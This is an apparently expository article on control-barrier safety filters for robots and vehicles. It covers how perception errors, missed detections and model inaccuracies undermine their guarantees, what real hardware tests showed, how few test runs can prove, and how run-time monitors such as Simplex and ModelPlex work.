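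Wheel sensors and an inertial sensor measured speed and tilt accurately. Position was estimated using an onboard stereo camera and software that tracks the camera's movement through its surroundings. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a motion-capture system and chose an error bound of 0.4 m. The robust filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway's computer.

With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line for the whole run, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimated and the true position stayed behind the line. In simulation, where the camera's position reading was a constant 0.4 m too low, the ordinary filter failed after 3 seconds and the robust one did not fail. The researchers also drove the Segway outdoors towards a wall of yellow boxes, and the robust filter stopped it before it reached them.

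The experiment shows that the failure happens with an ordinary commercial camera and that the repair works on hardware. It is weaker evidence that the repair is reliable, because the paper plots only one run for each filter and the 0.4 m bound came from the same machine and camera. A dark corridor or a blank white wall might well produce a larger error.

### Errors larger than the bound

If the camera's error reached 0.6 m, the theorem behind the Segway's filter would give no guarantee. Nanayakkara and colleagues offer a condition that doesn't require a bound on the perception error in advance. They treat a perception error as an error in the command, because the controller sends the command that suits the estimated state x̂ instead of the one that suits the true state x. If the command changes by at most K per unit of state, a perception error of δ produces a command error of at most Kδ.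 For the warehouse robot with α = 2 per second, misjudging the position by 5 cm near the line changes the command by 10 cm/s.

Their controller satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh + γ₁‖b‖ + γ₂‖b‖²,

where b = ∇h·g, as for the truck, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. A command error of Kδ can lower dh/dt by at most ‖b‖Kδ, which leaves two cases:

- If Kδ ≤ γ₁, the first added term covers the loss. The ordinary barrier condition still holds at the true state, so the plant never leaves the original safe set.
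- If Kδ > γ₁, completing the square as before shows that h never falls below −(Kδ − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). The plant stays in an enlarged set that grows with the error.

The truck's filter had only the squared term, so its guarantee covered an enlarged set no matter how small the error was. A filter with only the first term would protect the original set as long as the error did not exceed a threshold, and would guarantee nothing beyond that. Engineers still need to know δ to tell which of the two guarantees applies, but the filter can run without it.

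Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't work, because they make the command change more steeply with the state, which increases K and can shrink the tolerable error. They also make the plant behave more conservatively. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor whose intended path swings well outside the walls, with perception errors that always made the robot seem further from the walls than it was. The ordinary filter let it leave the corridor at an error of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 the robot stayed inside, but at the same error it kept close to the centre and didn't attempt to follow its path. All their tests were simulations.

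At the edge of the safe set, this condition requires braking at more than 8 + γ₁ m/s², which is more than the car can manage. The tightened rule for the wet road had the same problem.

### When a neural network does the seeing

A motion-capture system can measure a camera's error in a laboratory. On a road, the error of a neural network that estimates distance from images depends on the light, the weather and what is in view, so it may be much larger in some places than in others.

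Dean and colleagues connect the bound to the training data. For some simple regression methods, the error at a state is, with high probability, at most Lr + σ/√N, where N is the number of training images taken within a distance r of that state, L reflects how fast the right answer changes, and σ reflects the noise. Suppose Lr is 5 cm and σ is 60 cm. If the barrier condition tolerates an error of 20 cm at some state, the engineer needs more than 16 images near it. If it tolerates only 10 cm, the engineer needs more than 144. So engineers should collect more images where the barrier condition tolerates the least error, rather than spread them evenly. This formula doesn't cover deep networks. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning analyses usually concern the average error, while the proof needs a limit on the error at every state.

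Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, measure how the error varies and make no assumption about how the network works. Their method alternates between estimating the error and training the controller:

1. Run the perception system at sampled states and record the true and the perceived state each time.
2. Fit a Gaussian process that gives, for any perceived state, a region containing the true state with 95% probability. The region is wide where different true states look alike to the system.
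3. Train a neural controller and a neural barrier function together, with penalties wherever the barrier condition fails for a sampled state in the region.
4. If the condition still fails somewhere, take more samples there and start again.

After six rounds without success, the method returns a list of the perceived states that caused the problem, so engineers know where to improve the perception system. It takes most of its extra samples from states near the edge of the safe set, because a rough estimate is good enough in the middle of a lane.

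One of the three test systems was a simulated car with a front camera and a lane-detecting network. Each run started in a position from which the car would leave its lane within a second without steering. Without the error model, the car left its lane in 61% of the learned controller's 10-second runs. With the error model, that share fell as the number of samples grew, and it fell faster when the method chose the samples itself. Without the error model, 58% of runs were unsafe for a simulated vehicle with an artificial heading error of up to 57 degrees, and 85% were unsafe for a cart balancing a pole.

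Sun and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their 95% guarantee, which applies to each state separately and not to a whole trajectory. If a car processes 10 images a second, its true state will fall outside the region an average of five times in 10 seconds. Like the earlier learned certificates, the barrier function would need a full check before it proved anything.

### Perception contracts

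*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a perception contract as a map M that assigns to each true state a set of permitted readings. The contract must meet two conditions. Correctness, which engineers can prove, means that the controller keeps the plant in the safe set whenever the readings are permitted under M. Conformance, which they can only test, means that the real perception system produces only permitted readings in every environment the contract covers.

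For the car, M could permit any reading within 2 m of the true distance. Correctness can then be proved mathematically, and a controller satisfies it by braking as though the wall were 2 m closer than the reading. Conformance requires the camera and network to stay within that 2 m error in every kind of weather on the list. According to Miao and colleagues, researchers establish conformance empirically, by comparing inputs and outputs. Whether the camera conforms remains uncertain, but the contract specifies exactly what to test.

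*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies perception contracts to an aircraft landing by camera (6 state variables) and a drone flying through a series of gates (12 state variables). The method narrows the contract step by step until it identifies the states and environments in which the flight is safe. It can also find conditions, such as a low sun, in which the proof fails and the flight may be unsafe.

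During operation the controller has the sensor reading but not the true state, so it needs an inverse contract, which gives the set of states that could have produced that reading. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns such contracts from data and uses them for control. Miao and colleagues use a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty. Their controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the resulting set, for example the one in which the car ahead is closest.

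They tested this in simulated adaptive cruise control, using standard networks to detect vehicles and lanes on various roads and in various weather. The original system violated safety in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them and lengthened the journey by only 2.8% on average. The researchers link the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, meaning that the set of possible states left out the true one. Conformance is the unproven half of the argument, and it is risky to assume that it holds when it failed in more than a quarter of the 45 scenarios in this test.

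### Unfamiliar inputs

The bounds so far come from data that resemble what the system will encounter later. A network's error can far exceed any bound measured beforehand when an input is unlike anything in the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses this by widening the margin whenever an input looks unfamiliar.

The method needs an uncertainty score for each input. One version trains five networks, as Luo and Ma did, and measures how much their outputs differ. The other, called SCOD, uses a single network and checks whether it responds to the new input much as it did to its training data. The researchers find the largest ratio of true error to score on familiar data with known answers. During operation, the filter multiplies the current score by this ratio and uses the result as ε in the measurement-robust condition.

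They first tried it on a simulated racing car with a laser scanner. The perception network had learned from round obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre, and the test used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. With round obstacles, the ordinary filter brought the car to its goal every time. These are the results for the new shapes, over 1,000 runs per filter:

| | Ordinary filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with five networks |
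|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| True distance within the margin | not applicable | 20.6% | 70.3% |

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. The robot had trained on a sphere in clear conditions, then faced a cube in dense fog, and its policy steered it straight at the obstacle. With the ordinary filter, it collided in 2 of 100 runs in the training conditions and 97 of 100 in the fog. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in the fog.

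These results don't confirm the bound. With SCOD, the true distance lay outside the margin almost 80% of the time, so the robust condition's premise was usually false, yet the car still avoided the obstacle. The filter kept the car from pointing at the obstacle at all, which probably helped by leaving some room for error.

During calibration, Yun and Azizan discard data whose scores are far from the average before calculating the ratio, because a few inputs with a very low score and a noticeable error would make it enormous. Those inputs are confident mistakes, which a safety margin is supposed to cover. With all the data included, the ratio for distance more than doubled, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Yun and Azizan call their results empirical assurances that depend on the score's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. If a network is wrong about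 an unfamiliar scene and its score stays low, the filter keeps its narrow margin.

### Objects that the detector misses

A filter that has to avoid several obstacles usually enforces one barrier inequality for each obstacle the perception system detects. If the system misses a pedestrian, the filter has no inequality for that pedestrian, and increasing ε only makes the car keep further away from the obstacles it did detect. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, therefore distinguish failed detections from the state errors that measurement-robust barriers cover.

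Detectors miss people without any warning. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026) tested a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a standard collection of photographs. They then added a monitor that rejects images on which the detector seems unreliable. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, so it still missed about one person in six.

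A car takes many images of the same pedestrian, which helps if the misses are independent. At a detection rate of 90% per image, the chance of missing someone in five consecutive images would be 1 in 100,000. But suppose the detector always finds 90% of pedestrians and never finds the other 10%, perhaps because they wear dark coats at night. The rate per image is still 90%, but taking more images doesn't help. To allow for this, Ravichandran and colleagues set aside part of the permitted risk for situations in which detection fails altogether. In the remaining situations, they assume a lower detection probability than they would for independent images. The resulting probability of staying safe applies across many environments, not to a particular pedestrian.

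A tracking program can cover short gaps in detection by storing earlier detections. In a driving example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker keeps a record of a stopped car ahead through brief lapses but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker can't help with a car that the detector never found.

Because missing an object is so dangerous, designers can tune a detector to report anything suspicious. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) aims to miss no object in a critical area around the vehicle and treats ghosts, detections of objects that aren't there, as only a performance problem. With a barrier filter, ghosts can also compromise safety. If one appears 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, h immediately falls to −15 m and the filter requires more braking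 than the car can deliver, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) builds a barrier from probabilities for how many objects there are and where they are, and in its simulations false alarms occasionally push the barrier value below zero.

Even a perfect detector can't see a pedestrian behind a parked van. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of the car, h is −10 m in the first image that shows them. The proof doesn't apply because it assumes the car starts in the safe set, and here it starts outside. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore assumes a sensing range long enough for the speed at which the robot and obstacle approach each other, and states that hidden obstacles violate this assumption. Ravichandran and colleagues similarly assume that new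 information never makes the robot's current position unsafe.

The car can handle hidden space cautiously by treating the edge of what its sensors can see as a wall. With 15 m of clear view, it would have to slow to about 15 m/s. This doesn't work for a missed detection, because the space where the pedestrian stands looks empty.

### The price of caution

For errors that do have a bound, the allowances add up. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

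v²/(2a) + vτ + e,

where a is the braking it can count on, τ is the delay and e is the largest error in the measured distance. The table adds the allowances one at a time:

| Allowing for | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with braking at 8 m/s² | 6 m | 25 m | 56 m |
| A wet road, with braking at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 90 m |
| Also a delay of 0.1 s | 11 m | 42 m | 93 m |
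| Also a distance error of 2 m | 13 m | 44 m | 95 m |

At 20 m/s the required distance rises from 25 m to 44 m. If the car can see only 25 m ahead, it has to slow from 20 m/s to 14.7 m/s, or from 72 km/h to 53 km/h. It has to keep to the lower speed all the time, although on most days the road is dry and the camera is nearly right. The calculation also assumes that all three problems occur together at their worst. A guarantee has to cover that case unless engineers can show that it doesn't happen.

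Based on the table, a reliable way to tell that the road is dry would save 15 m of the extra 19 m at 20 m/s, while a perfect camera would save 2 m.

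## What happened when certified controllers ran on real machines?

The most direct test of whether a safety proof carries over is to prove a controller safe on a model and then run the real machine in the conditions the model describes. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did this in *Case Study* with a small racing car that a neural network steers through corridors. The proof ruled out any crash, but the real car crashed because its distance sensor misread shiny surfaces.

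### A racing car in a corridor

The car measures distances with a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays in many directions. Ten times a second, the network turns those distances into a steering angle. The throttle stays constant, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The proof needed two models:

- The nominal model of the car has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading.
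- The sensor model calculates from the car's position and heading which wall each ray hits and how far away that wall is, up to 5 m.

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor never comes within 30 cm of a wall during the next 7 seconds. In that time, the car rounds a right-angled bend and gets roughly to the middle of the next corridor.

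The researchers used Verisig, a program that rewrites the network as equations like those of the physical system, then calculates sets containing every state the car could reach. These sets become too large if the starting strip is wide, so the researchers cut it into slices at most 5 mm wide and checked each one separately. For the networks that passed, a slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, with the network accounting for about a tenth of that time. The sensor model was harder to analyze because near a bend a ray may hit any of several walls, and Verisig must calculate each case. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40.

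Twelve networks, each using 21 rays, then drove the real car. Verisig had proved seven of them safe. Of the other five, four exceeded the time limit and one made the program crash. The real corridor had the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each network drove ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the surfaces left as they were. Adding up the results gives these totals:

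| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 6 of 70 runs | 23 of 70 runs |
| Five without a proof | 5 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

According to the proof, the number of crashes in the first row should be zero.

The researchers attribute the crashes to LiDAR rays that bounced off shiny surfaces, which made the sensor register open space where there was a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, a later paper on the same car (2023), gives metallic surfaces as an example. Some rays failed even in the covered corridor, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes there to the same fault. To test this explanation, they repeated their simulations with five rays missing near the bend. One of the verified networks, which had crashed in all ten real runs in the uncovered corridor, stayed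 safe in 24% of these simulated runs. Another stayed safe in 83% of simulated runs and in nine of its ten real ones. They also tried to train a network that tolerates missing rays, but neither of their two training algorithms produced one.

In the covered corridor, networks without a proof crashed about as rarely (10% of runs) as those with one (9%), so the results don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there. The results do show that the model was fairly accurate when the rays worked.

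The training algorithm made a much bigger difference than the proof. In the uncovered corridor, the six networks trained with the DDPG algorithm crashed in 38 of 60 runs, and the six trained with TD3 crashed in 6 of 60. The DDPG networks were also harder to verify. Two needed slices of 2 mm, and the other four exceeded the time limit. A network needs thin slices if small changes in its input change its steering a lot, and such a network probably also copes badly with missing rays. So how hard a network was to verify may have predicted crashes better than whether it was verified, although with only two algorithms it is hard to separate this from other effects of the training algorithm.

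This proof used reachability analysis, but a barrier certificate would have failed for the same reason. It would have relied on network commands calculated with the same sensor model, in which every ray stops at the wall. A measurement-robust barrier wouldn't have helped either. If a wall 1 m away reads as 5 m, the error is 4 m, and few corridors have room for a margin that large.

*ROVER* (2025) made a smaller comparison of this kind. It checked a wheeled robot's policy in simulation, retrained the policy based on the results, and ran both versions on a real floor at a quarter of the original scale and half the speed. Both versions reached the goal, and the retrained version took a smoother path, but the real robot turned more often than the simulated one.

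### Filters on walking robots

Verisig could handle networks with about 250 neurons, but researchers can put a safety filter on much larger learned controllers. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) put one on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall with 23 motorised joints. A learned policy moves the joints, and the filter changes only the walking velocity the policy has to follow. The robot finds obstacles with an onboard LiDAR and tracks its position with an onboard camera.

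In the nominal model, the robot reaches any commanded velocity instantly, but a real humanoid sways and lags behind. The researchers therefore recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a network to predict the range of likely differences between the commanded and actual motion. The filter corrects the command for the average difference and allows for the spread. It requires the expected value of h at the next step to be at least a fixed fraction of its current value.

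Without a filter, the robot followed a planned path around an obstacle but didn't reliably avoid touching it. An ordinary barrier filter, which ignored the difference, either let the robot collide or was so cautious that the robot took almost twice as long to reach its goal. With the learned correction, the robot walked past the obstacle without touching it. It also walked outdoors among people, with a person holding a joystick. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so these results show that the correction can help but not how often the robot still collides.

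SHIELD guarantees a limit on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a short period. The limit depends on the variance of h, which the researchers estimated from the recorded data, and on the furthest that h can fall below its expected value in one step, which they derived from the length of the robot's steps. The proof covers a single obstacle. For longer runs, the limits for successive periods add up. In the paper's simulations a period lasted a tenth of a second, so a permitted risk of 1% per period would give a limit of 200% over 20 seconds, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

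Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, provide success rates. They rolled balls at a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to get out of the way using two LiDARs on its body. They compared a filter that plans several steps ahead, an ordinary barrier filter, and the two in series. They also rolled a yoga ball at a G1 humanoid. These are the shares of runs in which the robot avoided every ball:

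| Test | Planning filter | Barrier filter | Both in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten runs per entry. The researchers compared filters with one another but didn't test an unfiltered robot. They also tested a planner that had to keep its path clear of the ball but had no barrier condition, and it failed in every run with the slow ball.

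The planning filter failed because it updated its commands too slowly. The barrier filter failed partly because it accounts only for the present moment and its model again allows the robot to reach any velocity instantly. When a ball came fast enough, the robot would have had to move faster than it could. The braking car had the same problem at the edge of its safe set.

The safety proof for the complete robot, like Molnar and colleagues' proof, requires the velocity error to shrink fast enough. With a learned or factory-made walking controller, engineers may not know how fast the error shrinks. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest starting with very cautious settings and loosening them until the robot performs well enough. So in practice, engineers choose the settings by testing, as they did with the truck.

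Sensing also took considerable work. A map that simply marked each laser hit covered only 11% of the area that a rolling ball occupied. Smoothing the hits over space and time raised the coverage to 98%. A filter using the first map would have had no constraint for most of the ball.

A simple model can also leave out the part of the robot that causes the damage. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Go2 robot crossing a floor strewn with obstacles such as phones, packages and cables. A barrier filter that treated the robot as a simple vehicle allowed more contacts with the obstacles than the paper's own filter, which simulates the whole body and changes where the feet land. The paper's filter has no certificate and assumes the position of every obstacle is known.

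It is often unclear how to write down h for a robot arm. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes a 2025 experiment in which a learned policy had to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. The researchers trained networks to extract a state from camera images, predict how it changes and classify states as safe or unsafe. Without a filter, the robot spilled the contents. An earlier type of filter prevented the spill but also kept the robot from lifting the bag, while the new filter steered it to a grasp that worked. The equations, the state and the unsafe set all come from training data, so every premise of the proof depends on how well the training went.

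### Dips below zero

Under the theorem, h never becomes negative, which is a stronger condition than never crashing. On several real robots, h did become negative, but the robots did not crash.

*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) reports three flights in which a drone explored a hall without touching anything. In one flight, the barrier function h briefly fell below zero, and the drone's center came within 25 cm of an obstacle. The drone has a radius of 22 cm, so it cleared the obstacle by 3 cm. It had used up part of the 35 cm safety margin built into the barrier.

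The barrier function h also briefly became slightly negative on a wheeled delivery robot that avoided pedestrians using its own LiDAR and stereo camera. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* attributes this to model error and sensor noise, and reports that a buffer around the robot prevented a collision. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports similar dips in tests with a ground robot. Input-to-state safety predicts these dips, but a handful of runs can't show whether the buffer is larger than the deepest dip that could occur.

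In *LBA-CBF* (2026), a palm-sized drone had to avoid an upright cylinder while a fan blew at it or a load swung beneath it on a rope. Motion-capture cameras around the room measured its position. With an ordinary barrier filter, the barrier value h fell below zero in six of eight repetitions. A filter that continually re-estimated the disturbance from recent motion kept h at zero or above in all eight. The test strained the assumption that disturbances stay within their bound. The drone's controller was conventional rather than learned.

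Swarms are harder because they must satisfy many constraints at once. *GCBF+* (2024) uses a neural network to compute a barrier for each drone from its neighbours' positions, and reports four sets of experiments with real drones, which got their positions from base stations at the corners of the flight area. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) tested an earlier version in simulation and reports a safety rate of 100% with 16 or 32 drones but 99.3% with 128, where a valid certificate would have kept it at 100%.

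Even filters with a known formula for the barrier function h can fail when there are many obstacles. In simulations with 20 obstacles, *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) found that a barrier filter cut collisions from 19.4% of runs to 10.8%. According to the paper, the remaining collisions are consistent with constraints that no single command could satisfy together, and with errors from running the filter in discrete time steps.

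*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained a drone policy with a safety filter, then tested it in 18 flights without the filter, using motion capture instead of onboard sensors. Each obstacle was a stack of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, but the researchers gave the policy a radius of 30 cm to leave room for errors. In four flights a drone entered that larger circle, though no propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket. In one layout, two drones headed for the same gap and touched. The researchers found that the drones had followed their commands accurately and that the policy had sent them towards each other, a mistake that a filter is meant to correct.

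### How much do twenty clean runs prove?

The reasoning behind the scenario bound also applies to test runs. If each run fails independently with a probability of 14%, the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any failure rate up to about 14%. For n clean runs the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large:

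| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

At one minute per run, three million runs would take almost six years of nonstop testing, and a single failure would mean the engineers need even more runs.

Small tests can miss rare failures. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), all 720 simulated runs without a safety filter ended in collisions, and none of the same runs with the filter did. Over all the experiments, however, drones overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 filtered runs. A test of 20 runs would have had about a 0.5% chance of including one of those five. In each of the five, the filter found no acceptable command and sent the least bad one instead, so a premise of the safety theorem no longer held.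 Four of them were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, which a laboratory test with five drones would never produce.

When some runs do fail, the uncertainty is just as large. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin of error for ten trials at about 19 percentage points when the success rate is near 90%, which gives a range that extends to an impossible 109%. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0 or 1. For nine successes in ten runs, this interval extends from 55% to nearly 100%, so the true success rate of the Go2 that dodged two balls in 90% of runs could be anywhere in that range.

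Comparing two filters takes fewer runs when the difference between them is large. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' test with one fast ball, the combined filter succeeded in 100% of runs and the barrier filter in 30%. Assuming ten runs each, two equally good filters would produce such a gap in favour of the combined one only about once in 650 comparisons. With three balls the rates were 80% and 50%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in six comparisons. The eight drone flights with and without adaptation also leave little doubt that adaptation helped, but with so few flights, the adaptive filter's true failure rate could still be almost a third.

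A small difference in success rates takes far more trials to detect than a large one. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. *AttentionSwarm* (2025) reports success rates of 87% and 80% for two methods of flying drones, and mentions 15 runs of the experiment. If each rate comes from 15 runs, the two methods differ by one successful run.

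Most robotics tests are far too small for this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) says practical constraints often limit tests of robot arms to between 10 and 60 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes a robotics team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". That team runs 50 trials per task for each policy and condition, in random order, without telling the operators which policy is running.

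All these calculations assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials often share a setup or an operator, so 20 runs on one afternoon may provide little more information than a few would. Changed conditions are a more serious problem. One of the verified racing-car networks was safe in nine of ten runs in the covered corridor but in none of ten in the uncovered one, and even three million more runs in the covered corridor would not have revealed this.

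### Good conditions and good results

The published runs may also be better than typical ones, because a team usually adjusts its filter between series of tests and may report only the last series. Suppose a team tries five settings, each with a 14% chance of failure per run, and does 20 runs with each. The chance that at least one setting completes all 20 runs without a failure is about 22%, even though all five are equally safe.

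Readers often can't tell from a paper how well a controller worked on a real machine. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) says that papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the failures. Large numbers of trials are usually run in simulation, with hardware used only for a demonstration. For example, in Zhang, Singh and colleagues' *FAITH* (2026), a simulated humanoid with a learned filter keeps clear of a protected region in 99.95% of cases. The paper also reports tests of the policies on a real G1 robot, but it describes them as qualitative and says that the learned safety condition is not a formal certificate.

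Some of the proofs' assumptions also hold in a laboratory but would be doubtful elsewhere. Motion capture, for example, gives the filter an almost exact measurement of the machine's state. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a real drone avoided 10 moving virtual obstacles in one flight and 12 in another. A computer sent the obstacles' exact positions and velocities to the filter. The flights are a fair test of whether the filter can react in time on a real drone, but they don't test obstacle detection.

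Engineers can learn more from each run by recording the lowest value of h instead of only whether the robot crashed. If neither robot crashes, a run in which h fell to −3 cm counts as a success just like one in which it stayed above 50 cm, even though the first violated the safety condition. The measurement has to come from something other than the robot's own sensors, because sensor errors can make a violation go undetected, as happened when the camera overstated the distance to the wall.

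Testing the proof's premises directly also helps, because a run shows only whether the car crashed once or not at all, but it produces hundreds of sensor readings that engineers can compare with the model. In the uncovered corridor, a few LiDAR scans from a parked car near the bend would probably have revealed the missing rays before any network drove the car.

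## Can a run-time monitor catch a model that has stopped being true?

A road can be dry when the car sets off and wet an hour later, so testing the proof's premises beforehand is not enough. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the plant is still safe or whether it still behaves as the model predicts. If the check fails, a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to trust takes over from the policy.

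The classic design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha applied the design to aircraft in 2001 with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex switches control of the whole plant to the fallback controller, whereas a safety filter changes a bad command as little as possible.

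Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking whether the next state is safe can be too late, because machines have inertia. The system has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. If the braking car checks 10 times a second at 20 m/s on a dry road, it has to switch 27 m from the wall, which allows 25 m for braking and 2 m for the distance it covers before the next check.

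In the original Simplex, engineers must therefore prove in advance which states the fallback succeeds from, a task much like finding h. Mehmood and colleagues say that a standard optimisation method does this for linear plants, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones.

### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Black-box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues propose, needs no advance proof about the fallback. It checks one plan at a time:

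1. The policy proposes a command, such as coasting for the next tenth of a second.
2. The fallback controller writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with its own, such as full braking until the car stops.
3. A decision module simulates the plan in the nominal model. It accepts the plan only if the plant stays safe throughout and can then repeat the last command forever without danger.
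4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the module rejects the plan, or runs out of time, the stored plan stays.
5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the cycle repeats.

The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 28 m from the wall, and the plan is to coast for a tenth of a second and then brake fully. Coasting takes the car to 26 m, and braking stops it 1 m short of the wall, so the module accepts the plan. At 26 m, coasting for another tenth of a second would leave only 24 m, less than the 25 m the car needs to stop, so the module rejects the new plan and the car follows the old one and brakes.

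The proof of safety is by induction. If the stored plan is safe now, the rest of it is still safe after the system executes the first command, and only another safe plan can replace it. The policy and the fallback can both be wrong without endangering the plant, as long as the system starts with a safe plan and the module never accepts an unsafe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards one another. The fallback used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

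That last margin is about 15 cm, which is enough only because the simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations as the check. On the wet road, the module would accept the braking plan at 28 m, as on the dry one, and the car would hit the wall at about 12 m/s. Black-box Simplex removes the need to trust either controller but still relies on the model being accurate. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it overly burdensome, because conventional control theory relies on the same assumption. The module can allow for a range of braking strengths by computing every state the car might reach, but if the road may be wet, it then has to start braking more than 40 m from the wall.

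### Deriving the test from the proof

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, checks the model itself. It starts from a finished proof about a model that alternates between control decisions and physical motion. The proof shows that if a condition A holds at the start, a safety property S holds after any number of rounds. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the monitor only has to examine one round at a time. It checks whether the model allows any motion from the last observed state to the current one.

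Answering this by searching through possible motions would be slow, so ModelPlex uses logical rules to turn the question into a formula about the measured numbers, with a proof that the formula is correct. If every round passes, the model allows the plant's observed history, and by the theorem, S holds throughout every history the model allows.

Suppose the model predicts that a command of 8 m/s² produces a deceleration between 7 and 9 m/s². After a tenth of a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s. On the wet road it is 19.5 m/s, so the test fails and the monitor calls the fallback.

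Widening that range reduces the number of alarms but makes the car more cautious. A model that predicted exactly 8 m/s² would fail the test constantly, because no real car brakes so precisely. But the proof must hold for the weakest braking in the range, and at 7 m/s² the edge of the safe set moves from 25 m to 28.6 m. If engineers widen the range to between 5 and 9 m/s², the wet road no longer triggers an alarm, but the edge moves to 40 m.

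*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex monitors with those of Simplex. Both can stop an unverified controller from sending an unsafe command, but ModelPlex also checks that the plant complies with the whole model. It can check only motion that has already happened. If the car has passed every test so far, the proof covers its journey up to the last reading, but the model may stop being true just ahead, for example where the road is wet.

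### Noticing in time

The switch can prevent a crash only if the monitor can detect the deviation and does so early enough, and if the fallback's own proof doesn't depend on the premise that has failed. The wet road can make any of these conditions fail.

In the earlier example, a car coasts towards a wall on a wet road. A coasting car moves identically on wet and dry roads, so a monitor that measures only its motion cannot detect that the road is wet. The motion first differs from the prediction when the filter commands more braking than the tyres can give. By then the car can no longer stop in time, even if the alarm is instant. The monitor needs another source of information, such as a sensor that detects water on the road or a brief burst of hard braking well before the wall.

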